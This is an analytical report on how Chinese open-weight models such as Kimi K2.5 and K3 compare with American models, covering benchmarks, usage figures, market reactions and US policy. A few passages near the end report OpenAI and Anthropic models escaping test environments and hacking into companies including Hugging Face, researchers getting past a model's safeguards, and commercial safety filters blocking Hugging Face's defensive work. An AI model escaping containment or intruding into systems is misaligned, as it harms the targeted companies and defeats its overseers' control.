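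The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains the choice. Cursor compared K2.5 with GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2 on knowledge of programming libraries, keeping track of a file through many edits, and predicting the text of Cursor's own code. K2.5 scored best on the first test and DeepSeek on the other two. Cursor chose K2.5 for its general strength and because it ran efficiently on the company's systems. Cursor ignored scores on tests of coding agents because later training can change them drastically.

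Cursor then continued K2.5's pre-training, mostly on code, and briefly fine-tuned it. Finally, it trained the model with reinforcement learning on coding tasks in a close copy of Cursor's own product. It rewarded correct, concise code and penalised habits that annoy users, such as writing a to-do list and leaving it unfinished.

Cursor measured the result with CursorBench, a private test drawn from its engineers' real coding sessions. The median task requires changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Multilingual. CursorBench's requests are also much shorter, so the model has to work out more of what the engineer wants.

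| Model (% correct) | SWE-bench Multilingual, developer's own figure | SWE-bench Multilingual, Cursor's harness | CursorBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 73.0 | 65.1 | 36.0 |
| GLM-5 | 73.3 | 66.9 | 42.7 |
| Composer 2 | – | 73.7 | 61.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.8 | 75.8 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | – | 76.8 | 63.9 |

K2.5 was 5 points behind Opus 4.6 in the developers' own figures, 11 behind when Cursor ran the same test, and 22 behind on CursorBench. The ratio of Opus 4.6's odds of success to K2.5's also rises, from 1.3 to 1.7 to 2.5, so where the scores fall on the scale doesn't fully explain the widening gap.

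Of the three cases, Cursor's comparison is the closest to a controlled test on real work, but Cursor ran it, and a weak score for K2.5 makes Cursor's own contribution look larger. Cursor's harness may also have suited K2.5 badly, since the model lost 8 points on the public test when run in it, while Opus lost only 2. Even so, much of the 22-point gap could reflect a real difference.

Cursor built on K2.5 even though GLM-5 did better on CursorBench. A company's choice therefore doesn't even show which of two followers' models, as released, is better at the company's work.

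Composer 2 passed Opus 4.6 on CursorBench but stayed 2 points behind it on the public test. Cursor had trained Composer 2 in CursorBench's harness and on similar tasks, which would bias the benchmark as a test of general coding ability. But Cursor's customers want a model that does well on that kind of task. Moonshot's K2.5 didn't match the leading models at this work when it was released, but it was good enough for Cursor to close the gap with more training.

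Cursor used K2.5 again as the base for Composer 2.5, which roughly matched Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on coding tests at a much lower price, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*. Cursor says its own additional training accounted for 85% of the model's compute. That doesn't mean 85% of the model's ability came from Cursor, which would have needed another base model without K2.5. Cursor may soon have another base model. SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August (Cursor, 2026), and Cursor's *Composer 2.5* describes a much larger model that the two are training from scratch.

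### When a model is good enough

A company can reasonably adopt a model it knows is weaker if the task needs only a certain level of ability. For example, if the leader's and the follower's models can both summarise a support case well enough for an agent to take it over without rereading it, the company will probably choose on price or speed. Choosing the follower's model shows that it has reached the level the task requires, which could be far below the leader's.

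Even small differences in price add up at Airbnb's volume. If each of 250,000 daily summaries took 3,000 tokens, a model priced at 50 cents per million tokens would cost $375 a day, and one priced at $5 would cost $3,750. The difference over a year would be about $1.2 million. Slightly better summaries might not be worth the extra money.

The threshold argument also means that adoption can grow while the gap stays the same. If leaders and followers improve at the same rate, the followers' models become good enough for more tasks every year, and companies that care about price will switch to them for those tasks. Yasir Atalan, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told Sataua that companies were trying different models for different tasks rather than replacing American ones outright, and would use any model that was "cheap and capable enough".

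Companies have reasons besides price to choose these models. A company that runs a model on its own machines can keep its data there, although Atalan put the cost of suitable hardware at around $30,000. It can also continue using a downloaded model if the developer later changes the terms. *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026), from the House Select Committee on China, includes a July letter to DoorDash in which the chairmen themselves list customisation, less reliance on a few suppliers, cost and competitive capabilities among the reasons for choosing them.

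A business that needs a model's weights usually has to choose among followers. Cursor couldn't have built Composer 2 on Claude in the same way, because Claude's weights aren't public. There were also few strong American alternatives. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the best American open-weight model came tenth in the latest ranking that the committees reviewed, behind six Chinese ones. This weak competition is part of the reason Chinese models are popular among companies that want open weights.

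### What usage figures leave out

The most quoted usage figures come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many companies' models. *China's cheap AI flood* (Cheng, 2026) reports that Chinese models overtook American ones there in February 2026 and were processing more than four times as many tokens by July. It attributes the shift to price rather than capability. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) reports that Xiaomi's models reached nearly a fifth of all tokens on OpenRouter within a year of their first release. A model from Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery company, entered the top three in June, the month it was released.

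These figures exclude what the leading companies sell directly, including ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions. OpenRouter also makes it easy to switch models, so it probably attracts customers who care about price. A four-to-one ratio gives Chinese models 80% of the two countries' tokens on OpenRouter. If OpenRouter handled 5% of all use, and Chinese models had a 10% share everywhere else, their overall share would be 13.5%. The real proportions are unknown. The figures also exclude some use of Chinese models, such as when Airbnb runs Qwen on rented servers instead of through OpenRouter.

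Token counts are also a poor measure of what customers value. If Chinese models processed four times as many tokens as American models at a tenth of the price per token, customers would spend only 40% as much on them. A model that needs twice as many tokens for the same job will also appear twice as popular by this measure.

Fireworks AI, which hosts open models, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, according to Cloutier and colleagues. They say this is twice the volume of OpenAI's service for developers at the end of March. But the Fireworks figure is from August, and OpenAI's volume may have changed a lot between those dates. Some of Fireworks' traffic may also come from training, since Cursor used the company to generate practice attempts for training Composer 2.

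Download counts are further removed from actual use, since one download may serve millions of customers and another may be abandoned after a brief test. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, according to a study the site published in March 2026. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) counts more than 100,000 models on the site derived from Qwen.

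Even with these gaps, the growth in usage probably reflects better models as well as low prices. Cloutier and colleagues write that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, which is an exaggeration. They say Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, by contrast, can do many of the coding and agentic tasks behind Anthropic's growth. They estimate that Anthropic has added over $65 billion in annual revenue since it made its coding product, Claude Code, generally available in May 2025.

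### Why customers stay with the leaders

That revenue doesn't prove that Anthropic's models are more capable, because customers are also paying for the products around them. SemiAnalysis prefers Claude Fable 5 to Kimi K3 partly because of Claude Code and Claude Tag, even though K3 scores higher on the firm's own composite. The firm similarly says that OpenAI's coding product, Codex, was comparatively crude when GPT-5.2 beat Claude Opus 4.5 on its tests, which is why GPT-5.2 wasn't better to use. If the product can decide the choice between two leaders, a weaker product can also make a follower's equally capable model less useful.

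But SemiAnalysis also blames the benchmarks, because developers can build practice tasks that closely mimic public tests. Its account can't separate the two causes. That would require people to do similar jobs with both models in the same harness, without knowing which model they were using. The House committees reviewed some companies' internal evaluation records, which could contain better evidence, but press accounts of the report quote no scores from them.

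The harness affects test scores too. K3 scored 88.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in Moonshot's harness and 80.9% in Vals AI's, according to Gradient's *Hidden Capabilities Revealed* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 84.6% in Vals AI's tests, or 81.3% if tasks that went to a fallback after a refusal count as failures. K3 therefore trailed Opus 5 by 3.7 or 0.4 points, depending on how those tasks are counted.

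Leaders also benefit from trust and the difficulty of switching models. Snehal Antani, who heads the security company Horizon3.ai, told Sataua that start-ups using Chinese models risked exposing their code and customers' data to foreign surveillance. The House committees acknowledged that running a model on American servers greatly reduces that risk, but the model itself could still have flaws. A supplier to the US government might avoid Chinese models just because the chairmen want to bar them from federal contract work. If DoorDash needs six months to replace one embedded Chinese model, a company that has built its systems around Claude could need as long to replace it.

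### Results by profession

A company choosing a model for legal or tax work would learn little from an overall score. The top three models on the Vals Index in late July were within 0.4 points of each other, with Fable 5 at 75.1%, Opus 5 at 74.8% and K3 at 74.7%. Gradient, an investment firm, reports these scores and compares the models on individual Vals AI tests, which use the same harness for every model.

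| Vals AI test | Kimi K3 | Anthropic model |
|---|---|---|
| CorpFin v2 (finding answers in long credit agreements) | 71.6% | 71.8% (Fable 5) |
| Legal Research Bench | 44.2% | 55.3% (Opus 5) |
| MedCode (medical coding) | 18th of 76 | 1st (Opus 5) |
| MortgageTax | 33rd of 90 | 1st (Opus 5) |

K3 also came third of 76 on a test of building web applications. It was close to the leaders at coding and at finding information in a document, but further behind on tests of law, medical coding and tax. Gradient's explanation is that the first two tasks suit reinforcement learning because a program can check the answers, whereas the leaders pay experts for training data in the other three fields.

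The evidence for this division is only suggestive. Only the legal test has scores that show a large gap. K3's 33rd place on MortgageTax could be only a few points from first. Gradient doesn't say how much each test counts towards the index, so K3 may have made up for these deficits elsewhere, or some of the tests may not be in the total. Three weeks earlier, Gradient had also predicted a gap in expert fields, and it invests in companies that would benefit from one.

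Gradient also cites K3's accuracy on AA-Omniscience, which was 70% for software engineering but about 38% each for law, health and business. Without the leaders' results in the same fields, these scores don't show that K3 is further behind in law than in software, because the legal questions may be harder for every model.

The near-tie on the Vals Index didn't last. K3 scored about 58% in the later ranking that put DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 15th, a drop of about 17 points. K3's weights hadn't changed, so the drop presumably came from changes to the tests.

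## How claims of parity shaped the race narrative and policy

Airbnb and Cursor could test a follower's model on their own work before adopting it. Investors and politicians mostly rely on other people's summaries of benchmark scores, and on two occasions a single Chinese release changed those summaries within days.

### DeepSeek-R1, January 2025

DeepSeek published R1 and its test results on January 20, 2025. Fortune (2025) reported a week later that R1 matched or beat OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks, and that DeepSeek said its model cost under $6 million, or 3% to 5% of o1's reported cost. DeepSeek also advertised R1 as 20 to 50 times cheaper to use than o1, according to StratNews Global. On January 26, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 AI's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that started the space race.

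The next day the chipmaker Nvidia lost $593 billion in market value, a record one-day loss for any company on Wall Street, as Carew, Cooper and Banerjee reported in *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*. The Nasdaq index fell 3.1%, according to the same reporters' *DeepSeek sparks global AI selloff, Nvidia losses about $593 billion of value*. Electricity companies fell further than the index, with Constellation down 20% and Vistra down more than 25%.

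By Monday the scores were a week old and the cost figure had been public since December, but DeepSeek was now getting more attention. Its app had overtaken ChatGPT in downloads from Apple's store, and Andreessen's post had appeared the day before. The fall in electricity shares suggests that investors worried more about cost than parity, because a power company loses little if a Chinese model equals an American one but could lose a lot if models need far less computing. The roles of attention and cost are inferred from the timing and from which shares fell.

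The cost comparison was also weaker than it looked. The $6 million covered training DeepSeek-V3, which came before R1, while the figure for o1 covered its whole development. R1 matched o1 in mathematics but was far behind it on rare facts.

Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI recalled in The Washington Times (2025) that the company had told senior American officials it was four to six months ahead of its competitors. R1 appeared a little over four months after o1-preview, roughly as that estimate implied, but it still surprised officials.

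Two days after the crash, people already disagreed about whether American limits on chip exports were working. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that DeepSeek had come close to American models "7-10 months older" and that the limits were slowing Chinese companies down, according to Kowatek's *Anthropic’s CEO says DeepSeek shows US export rules are working*. Amodei probably meant V3, since the gap was smaller for R1. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress, because its engineers were learning to do more with fewer chips.

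### Kimi K3, July 2026

On the day Moonshot introduced K3, it claimed that the model was competitive with Claude Fable 5 and "substantially outperformed" several other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026). But the company also conceded in its blog post that K3 trailed both Fable 5 and Sol overall, as Gizmodo's *China Just Dropped Another Bomb on America's Frontier AI Companies* (2026) pointed out.

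Within days, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* declared that America's commanding lead was gone, citing K3's first place in Arena's front-end coding ranking and its place above Claude Opus 4.8 in Arena's text ranking at a 40% lower cost. It contrasted these results with CAISI's estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind, and suggested that this lead might have collapsed. Washington Examiner's *China’s ‘open source’ AI isn’t a gift — it’s a Trojan horse*, an opinion article, made the same comparison. But CAISI's estimate came from graded tests and Arena's rankings from visitors' votes, so some of the apparent collapse must come from the change in measure. On Epoch AI's index, K3 was still about five months behind.

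Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, published a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". It put the gap at "something approaching a matter of weeks", down from six to eight months, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. That fits the Artificial Analysis index, which ranked Moonshot's Kimi K3 third, ahead of a model less than two months older. Fedasiuk sounded less certain in an interview with the South China Morning Post, saying, "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on" (Chow, 2026, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*).

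On July 23, the British and American testing institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, published their assessment of K3's hacking skills, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited CAISI's tests as proof that the United States still led. The tests were a poor basis for so general a claim because they covered only hacking and the institutes called the results preliminary. The institutes estimated K3's overall hacking ability from one benchmark with 41 tasks, while the other models' ratings drew on more tasks and more kinds of hacking. The assessment does count against Gordon's suggestion that a Chinese company had built a "Mythos-level" model, since Anthropic's Mythos models are best known for hacking. But it didn't test whether K3 had caught up at web design or office work, where the evidence for parity was strongest.

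Share prices fell again, though less than in 2025. Towfighi and Isidore report in *Nasdaq, S&P 500 drop 1% after China’s latest AI breakthrough* that on July 17 the Nasdaq lost 1.4%, Japan's market 4% and Taiwan's more than 6%. Nvidia fell a little over 2%, or roughly $100 billion. K3 was only one of several causes. Oil had risen more than 4% that day after American attacks in Iran, and shares in Google's parent company were already falling on reports of a delayed model. One strategist told Towfighi and Isidore that markets had been looking for "any excuse to sell". An index of chip companies fell 10% over the week but only 1.6% on the Friday. It had lost about 8.5% by Thursday's close, mostly before K3 appeared.

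K3's price was also less alarming than R1's had been. Artificial Analysis put its average cost at $0.95 per task, compared with $2.75 for Fable 5 and $1.06 for Sol. K3 therefore cost 65% less than Fable 5 but only 10% less than Sol. In DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026), the technology specialist Alvin Graylin described a much larger gap, putting the price of Chinese models at a tenth of that of American ones.

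ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported that by mid-September K3 had fallen from third to ninth on the Artificial Analysis index, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI.

### The same number as comfort and alarm

American officials and advisers had been quoting estimates of the lead for some time. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave one before K3 while praising Mythos, the Miami Herald reported. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports another from David Sacks, an investor and White House adviser. Congressman Khanna's August letter to Lutnick (Khanna, 2026) includes a third.

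| Source of the estimate | Date | American lead | Conclusion drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | January 2025 | 7–10 months | Chip controls are working |
| Bessent | 2026, before K3 | 3–6 months | Mythos will keep America ahead |
| Sacks | June 2026 | 6–9 months | America's lead is short |
| Fedasiuk | July 2026 | Weeks | China has caught up |
| Khanna | August 2026 | 3–6 months | CAISI needs a permanent director and should test more |

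Bessent and Khanna both put the lead at three to six months, one to reassure and the other to warn. A lead of that size has no agreed meaning for policy, so people can use it to support whatever they already wanted to do.

### What each policy needs the gap to be

On July 17, the day after K3's launch, Constantin (2026), in *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows*, reported three diagnoses. Sacks blamed regulation, the investor Vinod Khosla blamed immigration policy, and the AI critic Gary Marcus questioned a trillion dollars of American spending on AI. Later that month, the Washington Examiner, which had published the "Trojan horse" article against Chinese open models, also ran *China blows past America on AI* (2026). That article started from the same premise and warned Congress against restricting open models.

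These arguments depend on different facts about the gap.

| Policy | Argument | Gap it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Tighter chip controls | Computing power is America's main remaining advantage | Any size, if more chips would help China close it |
| Looser chip controls | Scarcity has taught Chinese engineers efficiency | Small, and no larger than it would be without controls |
| Limits on distillation | Followers are close because they copy | Small, but larger if the copying stopped |
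| Bans on Chinese models | Companies are coming to depend on them | Small enough for companies to want the models |
| Support for American open models | Companies that need a model's weights should have an American choice | A gap between American and Chinese open models |
| Lighter safety rules | Delays would let China overtake | About as short as the delay |
| Talks with China | Neither country can control the risks alone | Small, or in Anthropic's version, large |

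The dispute over chip controls depends on how large the gap would have been without them, which nobody can observe. A five-month gap might have been two months without the controls, or eight. In Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China’s burgeoning AI efforts* (2026), analysts took Moonshot's K3 as a sign of the controls' limits. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, had said that a shortage of computing power forced the company to focus on research and efficiency. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, instead suggested that Moonshot had evaded the controls to build K3, which would be a reason to enforce them better.

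Computing power also limits how many people can use a model. Days after K3's launch, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers to save capacity for existing ones, Duncan reported in *As China advances in AI, Trump faces a new test*. American companies had more chips and data centres to serve customers, an advantage that no benchmark measures.

Anthropic wants tighter chip controls and action against distillation, and argues that America is most likely to succeed in safety talks with China if it keeps its lead. On July 17, Chinese President Xi Jinping said AI should be a symphony rather than a solo performance by one country, and promised cooperation with developing countries through a new World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026). If Chinese leaders think the gap is closing, they have less reason to accept terms that assume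 American dominance. The same belief may lead Americans to see more need for an agreement, since restraint by American companies alone would achieve less.

The case for limiting distillation rests on the claim that copying explains much of the follower's progress. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said distillation couldn't explain K3's performance, and Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow, agreed that K3's abilities were real. Ball's view carries extra weight because OpenAI would have gained from the opposite conclusion. Distillation may still have helped, and OpenAI itself was accusing Moonshot of it by late September. Limits would also be hard to enforce. Chan told PBS that separating illicit requests from ordinary ones would be like looking for needles in "an enormous haystack".

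A ban on Chinese models would hurt American companies more as those models improved, because more companies would be using them. In July 179 start-ups told the administration that restrictions would be a "tax on intelligence", according to The Standard's *Trump under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge*. A Chinese model can also be useful without parity. Also in July, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face, according to CEPA, a policy institute in Washington. Hugging Face turned to a Chinese model for its defence because the safety filters on commercial AI tools blocked its attempts to use them. The Chinese model was several months behind the leaders at hacking.

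For a policy of supporting American open models, the relevant gap is between the best American and Chinese open-weight models. In early December, Amazon's Ergo was about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro on the Progress Index. The policy would make sense even if Anthropic were years ahead, because Anthropic doesn't release its weights.

### How long a safety review can take

On July 17, Sacks called K3's results "concerning" and complained that America was hampering itself with data-centre bans and proposals for approving models before release, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Five weeks earlier, Anthropic had proposed that the government be able to block models that failed independent safety tests.

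Suppose a follower usually releases a matching model G months after the leader, and a review delays the leader's release by d months. If nothing else changes, then

new gap = G − d

A one-month review would use up two-thirds of the lead if the gap is 1.5 months, as scaling01 estimated for K3 on the Artificial Analysis index, or about a fifth if it is 5.3 months, as on Epoch's index. Reviewing every model for a month would shrink the gap by one month in total, rather than one month per model, as long as the company kept working on its next model during each review. The gap would shrink more if reviews also slowed development.

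The formula also assumes that the follower's schedule stays the same. If the follower learns by distilling the leader's public model, delaying that model delays the follower too, and the gap shrinks by less than d. Anyone who attributes Chinese progress mainly to distillation therefore has less reason to worry that safety reviews will narrow the gap.

A short gap can equally support stricter rules. Duncan points out that a lead in hacking gives companies and governments time to fix their software before similar tools become widely available. Rob Lee, of the cybersecurity training company SANS Institute, predicted that a Chinese open-weight model would match Mythos by the end of the year. That would give defenders about five months from July. Deregulating American models wouldn't give them more time, and American regulators can't directly control when a Chinese company releases its weights.

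Within about a week, Sacks was saying that "the Kimi Panic needs to stop" and that President Trump's light-touch approach was working. He had first cited K3 as a warning against regulation, and now he cited America's continuing lead as a reason to avoid it. He drew the same conclusion from a small gap and a comfortable one, so his position didn't depend on the size of the gap.

### What governments had done by December 2026

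After K3's release, the administration tried to defend open-weight models while punishing the method it believed Moonshot had used to build one. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that Kratsios praised legitimate distillation and called covert, industrial-scale distillation unacceptable. Bessent threatened sanctions and a place on the Entity List, which restricts a foreign company's access to American technology. The Commerce Department was investigating how Moonshot and other Chinese companies had used restricted chips. Trump threatened to block Chinese models, and Beijing called such threats "technological bullying".

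The table separates the stated reasons for the main measures from claims about how good the models were.

| Measure | Stated grounds | Role of model performance |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary American controls on Mythos and Fable 5, before K3 | Researchers got past Fable's safeguards | Concern about the models' own hacking ability |
| Homeland Security order on DeepSeek, July and October 2026 | Supply-chain security | Not a stated ground |
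| Commerce Department investigation, July 2026 | Possible breaches of chip controls | Not a stated ground, though K3 drew attention to the issue |
| House chairmen's recommendations, November 2026 | Security and dependence on China | Partly: American open models ranked poorly |
| China's draft export rules, October 2026 | Government approval for sharing technology abroad | Affects which models the rules cover |

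The Department of Homeland Security's order is the strictest of these measures. Secretary Markwayne Mullin issued it under a 2018 supply-chain security law, after a recommendation from the council the law created. The order requires civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they have, including third-party products built with DeepSeek's technology, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). Agencies can ask for exceptions, and the order doesn't cover national security systems. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, notes that the order doesn't restrict private use and that agencies will have trouble tracing DeepSeek inside other companies' products.

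The scope of the ban on derived products is also unclear. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, ask whether it covers Nvidia's Nemotron, whose training has relied heavily on DeepSeek's models. A strict reading could bar American models from federal use because of how they were trained.

The order's original date is July 24, eight days after Moonshot introduced K3, but the timing alone doesn't show that K3 caused it. The order names DeepSeek, whose best model was well behind K3, and the council had to review the evidence before making its recommendation. K3 might have hurried the signature, though nothing in the published grounds shows that it did.

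The House committee chairmen's November report recommended keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models. The first recommendation rests mainly on security and the difficulty of removing the models later. The second depends more on performance, because companies have little reason to switch to American open models that are much worse than the Chinese ones.

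Draft rules from China's Ministry of Commerce would require companies to get approval before sharing frontier models and certain other technologies abroad. Brand and Lambert think people overreacted to the draft, because it provides for automatic approval of open-source technology. Others they trust believe the ministry was more concerned about foreign companies buying Chinese start-ups, as Meta tried to do with Manus. Even so, once the approval system exists, the government could make approval harder to get. If Chinese leaders came to see their best models as strategic assets, parity might lead them to restrict the open releases that made those models popular.

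CEPA describes how the American government was also working on a voluntary framework for vetting American companies' frontier models before release. Officials discussed it with the leading AI companies after models from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped their test environments and hacked into companies. Those incidents explain the framework at least as well as competition with China does.

### Who gains from each reading

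Anthropic and OpenAI had something to gain from alarm about Chinese models in July 2026, since restrictions on cheaper rivals would protect their prices shortly before they expected to go public. But the same alarm could hurt them, because investors pay more for a company with a secure lead. An anonymous source close to the administration told Axios that every three to five months, leading companies or their allies proposed banning open-source models. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) doesn't name the companies. OpenAI's Greg Brockman reported no involvement in any talks with the administration about a ban.

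The people who welcomed Chinese models had interests too. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to developers of both open and closed models, said American companies should "absolutely" be free to use Chinese ones. The start-ups that wrote to the White House wanted cheap models. Fortune (2026) reported that Anastasios Angelopoulos, Arena's chief executive, said K3 might be the biggest release of the year. Arena had produced the ranking that supported the excitement. Moonshot, K3's developer, was preparing to sell shares in Hong Kong.

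Government officials benefit from good news about their own policies. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation in September 2025, NIST quoted Lutnick crediting Trump's AI plan for the report. MLex's *DeepSeek models bring security, censorship risks, US CAISI analysis finds* (2025) quotes more of his statement, including his description of DeepSeek as "trailing far behind". But an official who wants money or new powers benefits more when a rival is close behind.

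The claims may still be true. Ball's praise for K3 and Moonshot's admission that it trailed are more persuasive than most because each went against the speaker's commercial interest.

### Whether the claims changed policy

The history of proposed bans is the best evidence that perceived parity affects policy, but that evidence is mixed. In 2025, after the release of R1, American officials considered at least four measures, according to Axios' anonymous sources: putting several Chinese developers on the Entity List, publishing a security warning about them, making companies that hosted Chinese models liable for security breaches, and using supply-chain powers against the models. Officials who feared stifling innovation stopped all four.

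K3 revived the effort in July 2026. By then, Sriram Krishnan, an adviser who had favoured open models, had left the White House, security officials had more influence, and fears of AI hacking had grown. R1 had caused a bigger shock without leading to a ban, which suggests that alarm about parity was not enough on its own. The change in personnel may have mattered as much as the new model.

One of Axios' sources expected that pressure on companies would take effect gradually, through procurement rules, public campaigns and the threat of listing. A company that dropped a Chinese model for fear of future rules would be responding to the race narrative even if Congress never passed a ban. The effect would be hard to measure, because the company might also have switched to a better or cheaper model.

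The link to public opinion is weaker still. Nusca (2026), in *What will the White House do about China's new AI models?*, describes American voters as increasingly distrustful of AI companies, and CEPA also describes opinion as souring, but neither connects this to China's progress. That distrust could make voters want stricter rules at home while officials cite China as a reason to loosen them. An experiment could test whether parity claims change people's views on regulation by showing one group of voters a headline about Chinese parity and another group an unrelated headline.
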